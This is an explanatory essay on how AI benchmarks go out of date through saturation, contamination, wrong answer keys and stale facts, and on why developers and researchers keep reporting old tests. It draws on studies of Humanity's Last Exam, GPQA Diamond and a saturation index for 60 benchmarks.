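# Why outdated AI benchmarks stay in use, and how long new ones take to be adopted

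## What a benchmark is and how it goes out of date

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) explains that the word comes from land surveying, where a "bench mark" was a groove that supported a levelling rod and gave surveyors a reference point for elevations. Such a mark is useful because it stays in place. Similarly, an AI benchmark gives last year's model and this year's the same questions, so anyone can compare their scores. But models improve and the world changes while the questions stay the same, so the comparison eventually stops being informative.

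Developers (the companies and institutes that build and release AI models) use benchmark scores to market new models. The European Union's AI Act also gives benchmarks a role in several provisions, including the one for classifying general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Yet developers and researchers often keep reporting scores on a test after it can no longer distinguish between frontier models (the most capable models available at a given date). Newer tests can go months before anyone uses them, and some are never widely adopted.

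### From a written question to a published score

A benchmark has four parts: the tasks, the reference answers (the "key"), the scoring rule, and the conditions under which a model takes the test. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a good example because its organisers documented each step. They built this set of 2,500 difficult academic questions because leading models had scored above 90% on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. One HLE question asks how many paired tendons are supported by a certain small bone near a hummingbird's tail.

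Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) submit each question with the correct answer, a rationale that explains the solution, the academic subject, and their name and institution. Several frontier models then try to answer it, and it goes forward only if they fail. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test. Reviewers with graduate degrees suggested improvements in a first round, and organisers and expert reviewers approved the better questions in a second. According to Scale AI, the first public release had 3,000 questions, which the organisers later cut to 2,500. They also keep a private set to check whether a model does suspiciously well on the public one.

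In the test, each model gets a standard prompt to explain its reasoning and give a final answer. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares that answer with the key and allows for equivalent forms, such as a decimal in place of a fraction. The hummingbird question gets a 1 for a correct answer and a 0 for a wrong one. Stanford AIMS Lab displays HLE results as 1s and 0s in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each question. A model's accuracy is the share of 1s among the questions it took, so on the full set one question moves the score by 0.04 of a percentage point. For the 2,500-question version, Phan and colleagues report scores from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which took only the text questions and was also the judge.

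Test conditions get less attention than the questions, but they can change a score substantially. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collates results, found that four popular code libraries used four different prompts and three different default settings for the randomness of the model's output when running GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. It tried several combinations of prompt and randomness setting on one open model and got average scores from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, it could not distinguish this spread from chance. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, changing the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent) changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

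Some of the variation has nothing to do with ability. When Anthropic ran the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, infrastructure errors caused up to 6% of tasks to fail, and most of these errors were unrelated to whether the model could solve the task. Epoch AI gives no points for an answer in the wrong format, and Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would average 25%. Epoch AI also measured 55% over 16 runs for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose developer had claimed 65%. Two scores reported for the same benchmark may therefore not be comparable, and a lead of a point or two often means very little.

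### Five ways of going out of date

GPQA Diamond has reached *saturation*, the state in which the top models score near a benchmark's ceiling and the benchmark can no longer tell them apart. The questions are hard for people. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page gives scores of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. On 1 September 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. The gap between first and third is about one and a half questions out of 198, so the test has lost its *discriminative power*, the ability to show a real difference between models beyond measurement noise. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had already called the benchmark "clearly saturated" in May.

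Definitions of saturation differ. NLP News' *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* counts a benchmark as saturated once models outperform people. By that definition, GPQA Diamond would be saturated at the first score above 65%, with about thirty points of possible improvement left. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) replaces such rules of thumb with a formal index.

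*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which lets the model reproduce an answer without working it out. Eriksson and colleagues report that in 2023 the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests. The model regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none of the easy ones added later. Developers can also inflate a score without leaked questions, by tuning a model too closely to a popular test. NLP News describes a check for this on GSM8k, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Some Mistral and Phi models did about 10% worse on GSM1k, a newly created counterpart.

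An error in a benchmark's answer key is there from the first day, but it starts to matter when models become good enough to give the right answer and be marked wrong. The company FutureHouse compared HLE's chemistry and biology answers with the published literature and judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* points out that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and that the rules did not require a full accuracy check. The difficulty filter plausibly let more of these errors through, since a question with a wrong key passes it easily when models that answer correctly appear to fail.

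Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and classed the other 689 as uncertain rather than wrong. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the repaired set, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original wording or answer was at fault. These gains call for some caution because Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops AI models, and they relied partly on models' answers to find and repair faults. Part of the gain could therefore come from changing the answer key towards answers that models tend to give. But human experts made the final decisions, and the team released its records for each question so that others can check them.

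A benchmark also goes out of date when the facts in its answer key change. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, still has China as the world's most populous country, so a model that answers "India" loses the mark. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic fact-finder to compare the keys of five factual benchmarks with information online in July 2025. Among questions whose answers can change over time, between 24% and 64% had an outdated answer in the key. Such questions may be a small part of a test, and the fact-finder was right in only about 90% of the cases that people checked. Even so, GPT-4o-mini lost the mark for an up-to-date answer on 17% to 24% of these time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark.

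Finally, a benchmark can go out of date because its task stops mattering. This is the hardest to document, perhaps because nobody records a task's importance the way leaderboards record scores. Most of the cases that Eriksson and colleagues collect are of benchmarks that were poorly matched to real needs from the start. They cite Blagec and colleagues, who compared clinical benchmarks with the needs medical practitioners had stated. Most of the benchmarks did not meet those needs, and the most urgently requested tasks had no benchmark. Eriksson and colleagues also repeat Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about professional exams, that a lawyer's daily work isn't answering bar exam questions.

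A benchmark can fail in one of these ways and be sound in another. When HLE was released, models scored far below the maximum, but its answer key contained errors. GPQA Diamond can't rank the leading models but can still rank weaker ones, whose scores fall in the middle of the range. Contamination depends on the model as much as on the test. A Codeforces problem from early 2021 would be fair for a model whose training data ended in 2020. One fault can also hide another. Errors in the answer key lower scores, so models may seem to have room to improve on a test when they already answer nearly every question with a correct key.

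### Old tests and old models

"Outdated evaluation" can refer to two situations. In the first, someone gives an old test to a new model. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, still does this with GPQA Diamond, and OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra leads its table at 96.3%. In the second, researchers publish a new test or study whose results cover only models that developers have since replaced. The first situation calls for a different test, but in the second the test may still be good, and researchers need to run it again on current models.

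Jiang and colleagues study old tests, published between 2017 and 2023, but the models they used were also old. The eight models date from July 2023 to September 2024, so even the newest was about a year old when the paper appeared in October 2025. They also left out larger models and reasoning models. Their count of outdated answers still holds because it doesn't depend on the models, but their estimate of how many marks a model loses may not apply to current models.

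### Build time, adoption lag and retirement lag

Five dates mark the life of a benchmark. Someone decides to make it (t₀) and publishes it (t₁). Developers or researchers begin to use it regularly (t₂). It stops distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones (t₃), and eventually people stop using it (t₄). *Build time* is t₁ − t₀, *adoption lag* is t₂ − t₁, and *retirement lag* is t₄ − t₃. These names are for convenience in the sections below and are not standard terms.

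In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a staff member estimates that most benchmarks saturate within months and very good ones within a year or two. At that rate, a benchmark that takes a year to be adopted may be saturated before it is in regular use.

It is also not always obvious which dates to use. The HLE preprint appeared in January 2025, and by 12 February Fortune (2025) was covering the result of OpenAI's new research agent on it. That suggests a lag of only weeks, although one announcement is not yet regular use. The journal version came out in *Nature* only in January 2026, as the University of Sydney (2026) reported, so counting from then gives a negative lag. The date when use ends can be just as unclear. Vals AI has archived GPQA Diamond and no longer runs it on new models, while Artificial Analysis still does, so the retirement lag depends on whose use one counts.

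Calendar time is also an imperfect measure of lag because models improve faster in some years than in others. Some later comparisons therefore measure lag in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a statistical fit that gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), which is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are informative, and it warns that values may shift slightly as new results come in.

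### The kinds of evidence

No one kind of evidence covers all five dates. Theoretical arguments offer reasons why people would keep an old test, but can't establish how often people keep one for those reasons. Statistical studies of scores are best suited to dating the loss of discriminative power. Counts of what developers report help date the start and end of use, but developers may run tests without publishing the results. Studies of academic papers help date use by researchers, though a paper may cite a test only in passing. The histories of MMLU, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified give the order of events and sometimes people's stated motives, but these three tests are famous and so probably not typical.

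Cost records are mainly evidence about how long benchmarks take to build. They matter most for safety benchmarks, which test for dangerous capabilities, harmful behaviour or resistance to misuse. For these, expense may also keep old tests in use, and reviews of the safety benchmarks in use can show whether it has. Trials of remedies, including proposed criteria for *deprecation* (a public notice that people should stop using a benchmark), are the closest thing to an experiment on causes. If a remedy removes a supposed cause and the old test stays in use, something else was probably keeping it there.

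## Arguments for why old benchmarks stay in use

In 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still reporting scores on MMLU, GSM8k and HumanEval (a set of short programming problems), although GPT-4 could already solve nearly all of GSM8k with prompting tricks. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) suggests three reasons why people kept using tests with well-known flaws: researchers and companies have different interests from the people who use AI models, good replacements are hard to build, and claims about general intelligence attract the press and investors. The paper doesn't measure how much each reason matters. Other writers have made more specific arguments, most of them also without measurements.

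### Comparability

The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) quoted the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who said a widely used benchmark is hard to leave "simply because people want to see comparisons of a new model with previous models". A Google spokesperson similarly said that the company's benchmarks help researchers place its progress within the wider field. The article also reported that Google's chief executive announced in December 2023 that a version of its Gemini model had scored 90.0% on MMLU, and that Mark Zuckerberg soon countered that Meta's Llama was already at around 82. Most readers would need both scores to make much sense of either.

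Narayanan's remark can be expanded into a fuller argument:

1. A score is informative only beside other models' scores on the same benchmark.
2. The old benchmark has many such scores, and a new one has few.
3. A developer can't supply the missing scores by itself.
4. So a developer who switches alone loses its comparisons, and each developer stays with the old benchmark.

The first premise is too strong. Readers can also compare a score with a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks, as Google did when it called Gemini the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU. The Epoch Capabilities Index can also compare models that have no test in common, for example when each shares some tests with a third model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents the index's method and applies it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38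 benchmarks. The method still needs some overlap between the tests that different models have taken. The paper leaves out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, and its difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest tests, on which few models had done well. The index is therefore least helpful to a developer who moves early to a new test.

The third premise is the weakest. A developer can run its rivals' released models on the new test, and independent organisations such as Epoch AI already run many models under consistent conditions. "Humanity's Last Exam" published scores for several companies' models along with its questions. Missing scores therefore add work more than they prevent adoption. However, readers may have good reason to distrust a developer's measurements of its competitors, since test conditions can change a score by several points.

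### A worked example of switching

In this example, which uses invented numbers, ten developers each choose one benchmark to report. The value of a report is the benchmark's discriminative power multiplied by the number of other developers who report the same benchmark. The old benchmark has a power of 1 and the new one a power of 3.

While all ten developers use the old benchmark, each report is worth 1 × 9 = 9. If one developer switches alone, its report is worth 3 × 0 = 0. If all ten switched, each report would be worth 3 × 9 = 27, but no developer gains by switching first.

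Now suppose that *k* of the other nine developers have already switched. The remaining developer gets 3*k* by joining them and 9 − *k* by staying, so switching pays when

3*k* > 9 − *k*, or *k* > 2.25.

Suppose ten developers use an old benchmark, and each gets a benefit of 1 for every other developer it can be compared with there, or 3 on a new benchmark. If two have switched, a third would get 6 by joining them and 7 by staying. Once three have switched, a fourth would get 9 by joining and 6 by staying, so all the remaining developers do better by switching. Until they do, the first three are worse off, because each gets 6, compared with 9 before anyone switched and 7 if it went back alone. Five developers would have to switch together for all of them to be better off immediately, with 3 × 4 = 12 each.

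As the old benchmark saturates, its power *p* falls and the condition becomes *k* > 9*p*/(3 + *p*).

| Power of the old benchmark | Value of a report while all ten use it | Others who must have switched before switching pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Even in the last row, a lone switcher gets 0 whether it moves or stays. Saturation reduces the loss from leaving the old benchmark, but in this example it never gives anyone a reason to leave first.

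The example's biggest omission is that real developers can report several benchmarks at once. A developer who reports both tests keeps the 9 comparisons from the old one and adds any from the new one, so trying the new test requires only the effort of running it. The example fits best where that effort is large or where readers look at a single headline number. It also leaves out independent testers, who can produce the comparisons without waiting for developers to switch. Finally, it treats all ten developers as equals. A score from the maker of a leading model probably attracts far more comparisons than a score from a minor developer, so one such maker might be enough to start the move to the new test.

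The example also assumes that developers want to inform their readers. They may prefer whichever comparison makes their own model look good.

### Incentives

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers have little reason to retire a benchmark that supports claims of superiority. According to the paper, scores are used commercially, and flawed or outdated tests often inflate them. Changing tests would also interrupt leaderboards, undercut earlier claims and complicate public messaging. The paper concludes that, since no regulator requires anyone to check whether a benchmark is still valid, people keep using old ones.

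There is good evidence that developers care about scores. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. This is evidence of how far a developer may go for a high score, but it doesn't show a preference for old tests. In another case from the same paper, a commercial motive seems to have drawn a developer towards a new test. When OpenAI announced its o3 model at the end of 2024, it advertised the result on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark that was then new. OpenAI had funded the benchmark's creation and had agreed with the organisation that created it to keep this secret until the announcement.

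The company in first place on a saturated test such as GPQA Diamond has no real lead to advertise, so it should want a harder test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Indian models have their strongest results on these two tests. As the paper warns, a developer may also omit a test because of cost or positioning, so the missing scores don't prove that saturation was the reason.

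This suggests a narrower version of the incentive argument. A saturated test is of little use to the leading developer, but it lets a weaker developer show that its model is only a few points behind the best. An inflated score can also help the leader if customers read 95% as a grade and don't compare it with competitors' scores. Both incentives are plausible, but neither gives every developer the same reason to keep the same test.

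Developers may want to keep different benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared each model's actual scores with those its overall capability would predict. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images as well as text, while Google's Gemini models tended towards the reverse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence of specialisation. If each company reports the tests that suit its models, companies would be more likely to report different benchmarks than to all keep the same old one.

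The claim that changing tests is disruptive also needs better support than San Joaquin and colleagues give it. They cite *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025), a commentary on how benchmarks shape machine learning's sense of progress. Campolo stresses that benchmarks keep models comparable over time. But he also describes engineers responding to saturation by designing harder benchmarks, while top models continue to replace one another in an orderly way. By his account, the field seems able to replace its tests without much disruption.

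### Early success and the benchmark lottery

A benchmark may also owe its position to the attention it got soon after its release. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a post going viral on social media, because early submissions and citations attract more of them. An influential paper can have the same effect. A test of subject-verb agreement became more popular after researchers used it to show that recurrent networks, an older type of model, could handle hierarchical structure better than Transformers, the type that later dominated the field. Eriksson and colleagues add that researchers often introduce a benchmark along with a model, and the benchmark can become an unplanned standard if the model becomes popular. Their most extreme example is the "Lena" picture, long a standard test image in computer vision, which came from the November 1972 issue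 of *Playboy*. According to the most credible account, researchers needed an image and someone walked in with a copy.

"The Benchmark Lottery" examines how such accidents affect which models rank highest. Dehghani and colleagues compared the scores of more than 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, and six different models came first depending on the choice. For the top three or top five places, almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed. On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs, the model with the best overall score didn't come first on any of the five individual tasks they list. In their test of 32 image models on 19 tasks, the rankings on single tasks had an average correlation of only about 0.60 with the overall ranking, where 1 would mean identical order, and for some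 tasks the correlation was negative.

A benchmark that becomes standard by luck can determine which methods seem best. In GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, seven of the eight tasks involve relating two or more pieces of text, which suits Transformers particularly well. Researchers then build on the winning methods and tune them, often with tricks that work only on that benchmark. New kinds of models are judged on a test that existing models are already tuned for, and researchers who have invested in the winning methods have little reason to ask for a different one.

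The rankings are strong evidence that the choice of benchmark can change the winner. Dehghani and colleagues have only the social media analogy and a few cases to support their claim that early success keeps a benchmark in use. Some benchmarks may have attracted early users because they were better.

The results also come from a time when developers usually trained a model further for each task. General-purpose models seem to perform more consistently from test to test. Ho and colleagues summarized each model's capability in a single number, which accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. But their models range from weak to very strong, which makes consistency easier to find. The ten best models were all within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a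 year. With models that close together, the choice of benchmark could easily still determine which one ranks first.

### Habit, tools and reviewers

Eriksson and colleagues find that the field expects researchers to show results on the dominant benchmarks even when a more specialised test would suit their work better. Dehghani and colleagues say peer review enforces this, because reviewers complain when a method hasn't been tested on a certain dataset, and over time authors settle on safe choices. They manually checked the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and all of them used GLUE. This fits their account, but highly cited papers are all successes, and finding out whether reviewers punish authors for leaving out a standard test would require looking at rejected papers too.

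Reviewers have no say over a company's product announcements, so if commercial developers use old benchmarks out of habit, the habit must come from their staff and software. San Joaquin and colleagues say that benchmark makers may resist retiring their benchmarks because they want to protect their earlier work, internal tools and reputation. They attribute this to Eriksson and colleagues, whose review doesn't discuss internal tools. The review does report McIntosh and colleagues' finding that many benchmark frameworks are slow and complicated to implement, with evaluations that can take weeks or months. A team that already has an old benchmark running would avoid that work by continuing to use it.

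Rerunning an old benchmark is cheap, while running a new one for the first time is expensive. This argument for keeping old benchmarks is often called a sunk-cost argument, but money already spent on software isn't in itself a reason to keep using it. Cheap reruns explain why a developer would keep an old test alongside a new one, but not why it would refuse the new one, unless time or staff are short.

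Campolo describes two further attractions of a settled benchmark. He repeats the linguist Mark Liberman's story of researchers who resented it when their funders began to rank them, but were soon testing their own systems as often as they could. Liberman compared the cycle of training and testing to gambling. This explains attachment to benchmarks in general better than attachment to old ones, because a new benchmark with automatic scoring should be just as addictive. Campolo's second point, which does apply to old benchmarks, is that he thinks this culture of testing works best when researchers accept a single benchmark and set aside their disagreements about theory. Replacing that benchmark would presumably reopen the argument about what to measure.

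### The case for keeping old tests

Old benchmarks are also still useful for some purposes, such as measuring progress over long periods. No single test covers the whole period. GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better, and recent models would probably get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. By linking old and new tests, Ho and colleagues estimated that the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But linking requires only that some models be evaluated on both an old test and its successor, so it is a good reason to use both for a while but a poor reason to run WinoGrande on every new model indefinitely.

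Old benchmarks can also help developers detect faults. Dehghani and colleagues recommend that reviewers treat a benchmark score as a sanity check on a new method, without demanding that it beat the top result. Developers could apply the same idea to new versions of a model. A saturated test can't show much improvement, but if a score falls from 95% to 85%, there is probably a fault in the model or in the test set-up. A company can run such checks without publishing the results, so this use doesn't explain why companies include the scores in announcements.

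A better reason to publish scores on an older test is that it can still rank small models, which may all score near zero on the hardest new tests. The developer of an Indian model may report MMLU because it makes a weaker model look close to the frontier, or because it suits a model of that strength. Readers can't tell which from the published score, because it would be the same in both cases.

Finally, a saturated benchmark might be good news, because it could mean that models have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral and say that complete mastery would be desirable, but they think their results suggest that saturation often means only that the top models have become hard to tell apart. Saxon and colleagues point out that an answer key would also score 100% on an exam, though nobody would call it intelligent. Even a perfect score on the old benchmark therefore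 can't show mastery unless the models can also answer newly written questions of the same kind.

### What each argument predicts

If comparability keeps old benchmarks in use, developers should stay with them for a long time, then switch at around the same time, soon after a few prominent companies do. They should also adopt a new test sooner if an independent organisation has already run it on many models. If developers instead switched gradually and independently of one another, that would count against this explanation.

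Under the narrower form of the incentive argument, companies with the best models would drop a saturated test early, while companies with weaker models would keep using it. Developers would also leave out tests on which their latest model did badly, whether the tests are old or new. If the leaders keep putting a test in their headlines when they are all tied on it, they must have another reason.

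The argument that early success keeps a benchmark in use is harder to test, because it is difficult to measure quality separately from popularity. If the argument is right, a benchmark's use in its first months, or its association with a famous model, should predict its later use even among benchmarks of similar quality. The most promising test would compare similar benchmarks that came out at about the same time.

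If habit keeps old tests in use, they should persist alongside new ones, and for longer in peer-reviewed papers than in product announcements. Official notices that a test is out of date should also have little effect while it remains part of the standard software. If old tests stay in use because replacements are hard to build, a difficulty Saxon and colleagues point out, they should last longest in the areas where new ones are hardest to make, and a good replacement should displace them fairly quickly.

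If people keep old benchmarks mainly because they are useful, the scores should survive in reports on small models and in studies of long-term trends, and disappear from comparisons between frontier models. The incentive argument also gives reason to expect MMLU scores from developers of weaker models, but the other results those developers publish could help distinguish the two explanations. A company that wants to inform its readers should sometimes report poor results on harder tests, which a company that only wants to look competitive is likely to leave out.

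## Statistical studies of benchmark saturation

Testing several of these predictions requires knowing when a benchmark lost its ability to distinguish between models. In work presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure this loss for 60 text benchmarks. For each one, they recorded the scores of the top five models and checked whether the gap between first and fifth place could be distinguished from measurement noise. By their index, 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation.

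### The saturation index

Let s₁ and s₅ be the scores of the first and fifth models, written as fractions, and let n be the number of questions. The calculation begins with the standard error of the gap, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone could produce:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^0.5]

The textbook formula divides by the number of questions, n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by an *effective size*, the square root of n. A test with 2,500 questions therefore counts as if it had 50. Some reduction makes sense because a model that fails one question often fails similar ones, so each extra question adds less information than an independent one would, but the square root is a very large reduction.

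The gap divided by its standard error gives the normalised range R, and R gives the index S:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

S is 1 when the first- and fifth-ranked models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

A test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, has an effective size of about 14. For two hypothetical scores of 94% and 90%, the standard error is about 0.102, so R is 0.04/0.102, or about 0.39, and the index is about 0.86, which counts as high. If all 198 questions counted in full, the same scores would give a standard error of about 0.027, an R of about 1.47 and an index of about 0.115, which is low.

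When Akhtar and colleagues changed this setting, only 18.3% of the benchmarks (11 of 60) stayed in the same bin, although the ranking of the benchmarks held. Replacing the square root of n with n multiplies R by the fourth root of n, which is about 3.8 for 198 questions and 10 for 10,000. Every R therefore rises, and most benchmarks drop to a lower bin. But the multiplier changes slowly with the size of the test, so a benchmark that was more saturated than another usually remains so. The index is thus fairly good evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated, but much weaker evidence about how many are saturated, because the "nearly half" figure depends on the choice of the square root.

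Counting every question in full would not be neutral either. If five equally able models take a test and their scores vary independently, the gap between the best and worst scores will average about 1.6 times the standard error in the formula by chance alone. That gives an index of about 0.07, so five equal models would seem easy to tell apart. Real models share many of their mistakes, and the top five usually come from a larger pool, both of which make the gap smaller. The best setting is probably between the two.

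Akhtar and colleagues give five benchmarks as examples:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth, in points | R | Index | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.11 | 0.99 | Very high |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.92 | Very high |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.90 | 0.51 | 0.77 | High |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.70 | 0.78 | 0.55 | Moderate |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.40 | 1.23 | 0.22 | Low |

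The two benchmarks at the top differ in how much room they leave for improvement. On MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, so there was almost nothing left to gain. On LiveBench, a general test whose makers regularly replace its questions, the top models were also almost tied, but at only about 79%. This is *stagnation*, where the top models can't be told apart although their scores are far from the ceiling. The index can't distinguish stagnation from saturation in the narrower sense, because its formula depends mainly on the gap between the top scores. A value of 0.99 could mean either, so a reader also has to look at the scores.

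The index can also be low enough to suggest a test is unsaturated when the top model has little room left to improve. If the best model scores 98% on a 41-question test and the fifth-best scores 70%, the index is only about 0.11, but the best model has missed just one question. The same company's next model can show almost no progress on that test.

The scores also go out of date quickly. For GPQA Diamond, Akhtar and colleagues list top-five scores ranging from 82.9% (GLM 4.6) to 87.7% (Grok 4), well below the 95% that leading models had reached by September 2026. Their table also gives the benchmark 564 questions, when it has 198. This error makes little difference here because the index is high either way, at about 0.80 with the wrong number and about 0.88 with the right one. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on evaluation and safety, cites the count of 29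 and stresses that such a result depends on which models are compared and how they were tested.

### Six hypotheses about what speeds up saturation

Akhtar and colleagues also recorded 14 properties of each benchmark and used them to test six common beliefs.

| Hypothesis | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
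| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | Higher rate for English-only tests, but these were older |
| Tests written by people resist saturation better than synthetic or hybrid ones | Expert-written, crowdsourced and synthetic tests | Some support for expert-written tests, but the groups differed in age |
| Closed formats, such as multiple choice, saturate faster than open answers | 28 closed, 31 open | No meaningful difference |
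| Older and more popular tests saturate faster | All 60, by age, citations and use in developers' reports | A rise with age that was not statistically significant, and no significant link with popularity after adjusting for age |
| Tests built from templates saturate faster than other tests | 14 templated, 46 others | No significant difference |

The first result has attracted attention because many benchmark makers keep their questions secret. Akhtar and colleagues advise them not to rely on secrecy alone as a long-term defence. Four private benchmarks are too few to establish this, though the advice may be sound. Four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would have about a 6% chance of all being unsaturated. Even if all four private benchmarks had been unsaturated, the result would have narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so the study had almost no chance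 of detecting a benefit from secrecy.

Secrecy is also meant to prevent contamination. A private benchmark could do so and still have the same index as a public one, if several companies' models can answer 97% of the questions without having seen them in training.

The evidence that older benchmarks are more saturated is mixed. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle one and 0.60 in the oldest. Akhtar and colleagues describe this trend as modest and not statistically significant. With only 60 benchmarks in three groups, moving a few to a different group could remove it. Yet their discussion calls age the strongest factor, based on a regression that estimates the effects of several properties together. In that regression, age and the number of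 questions had the most consistent effects.

The link between larger tests and lower saturation comes partly from the index's formula, which includes the number of questions. Scores of 94% and 90% give an index of 0.86 on a test with 198 questions and 0.34 on one with 10,000. This isn't an error, because larger tests do measure small differences better, but it makes the regression's finding partly true by definition. The regression accounts for about 88% of the variation in the index, but this close fit is less impressive because the model has many predictors for only 60 benchmarks, and one of those predictors is used to calculate the index.

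More surprisingly, 42.9% of young benchmarks had already reached a high saturation index within two years. If age were the main cause of saturation, most of them should have been safe. Perhaps their makers set the questions at a level that the best models were about to reach. Difficulty at release would be an obvious predictor to add. Akhtar and colleagues didn't include it, although they recorded the best score in each benchmark's original paper, such as GPT-2's 6.9% on MATH-500 and GPT-4's 38.8% on GPQA Diamond.

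Tests written by experts had lower saturation than other tests of comparable age. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that careful design can extend a benchmark's useful life, but experts also tend to write harder questions, so their tests may last longer only because they start out harder. Expert authorship does not always prevent saturation, since MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond are both in the expert-written group and both have a high saturation index. Synthetic tests, with questions written by language models, also had low saturation so far, but most were too new for a fair comparison.

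The 40 benchmarks with documented faults, such as wrong answers or contamination, were more saturated than the 20 without. They were also older, averaging 51.5 months against 30.9. Faults may help models reach high scores by shortcuts. Alternatively, people may have had more time to find faults in old tests, or benchmark makers may have become more careful. Faults can also hold scores down, as in SWE-bench Verified, where flawed tests rejected correct programs.

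The index is also biased for outdated tests, because Akhtar and colleagues took their scores from public leaderboards, many of which nobody updates regularly. If developers stop submitting new models to a benchmark, its top five scores stop changing. An abandoned test may then have a wide gap between first and fifth place and look unsaturated, even if the current frontier models would all get nearly everything right. The index is most reliable for benchmarks that people still use.

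### Benchmarks that never found users

The sample of 60 consists mostly of well-known tests. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers a much larger and older set. It uses results for 3,765 language processing and computer vision benchmarks from Papers With Code, a website that gathered published scores, to trace how the best score on each changed between 2008 and mid-2021. Most models in that period were specialised for one task, so the rates of improvement in the study don't apply to current models, but no later study covers unpopular benchmarks as thoroughly.

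Only 1,935 of the benchmarks, or 51%, had results from three or more points in time. The others had results from at most one date after launch. Use of the 1,935 was very uneven. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others together. Over all years, the same was true of the top 10% of language datasets and the top 5% of vision datasets.

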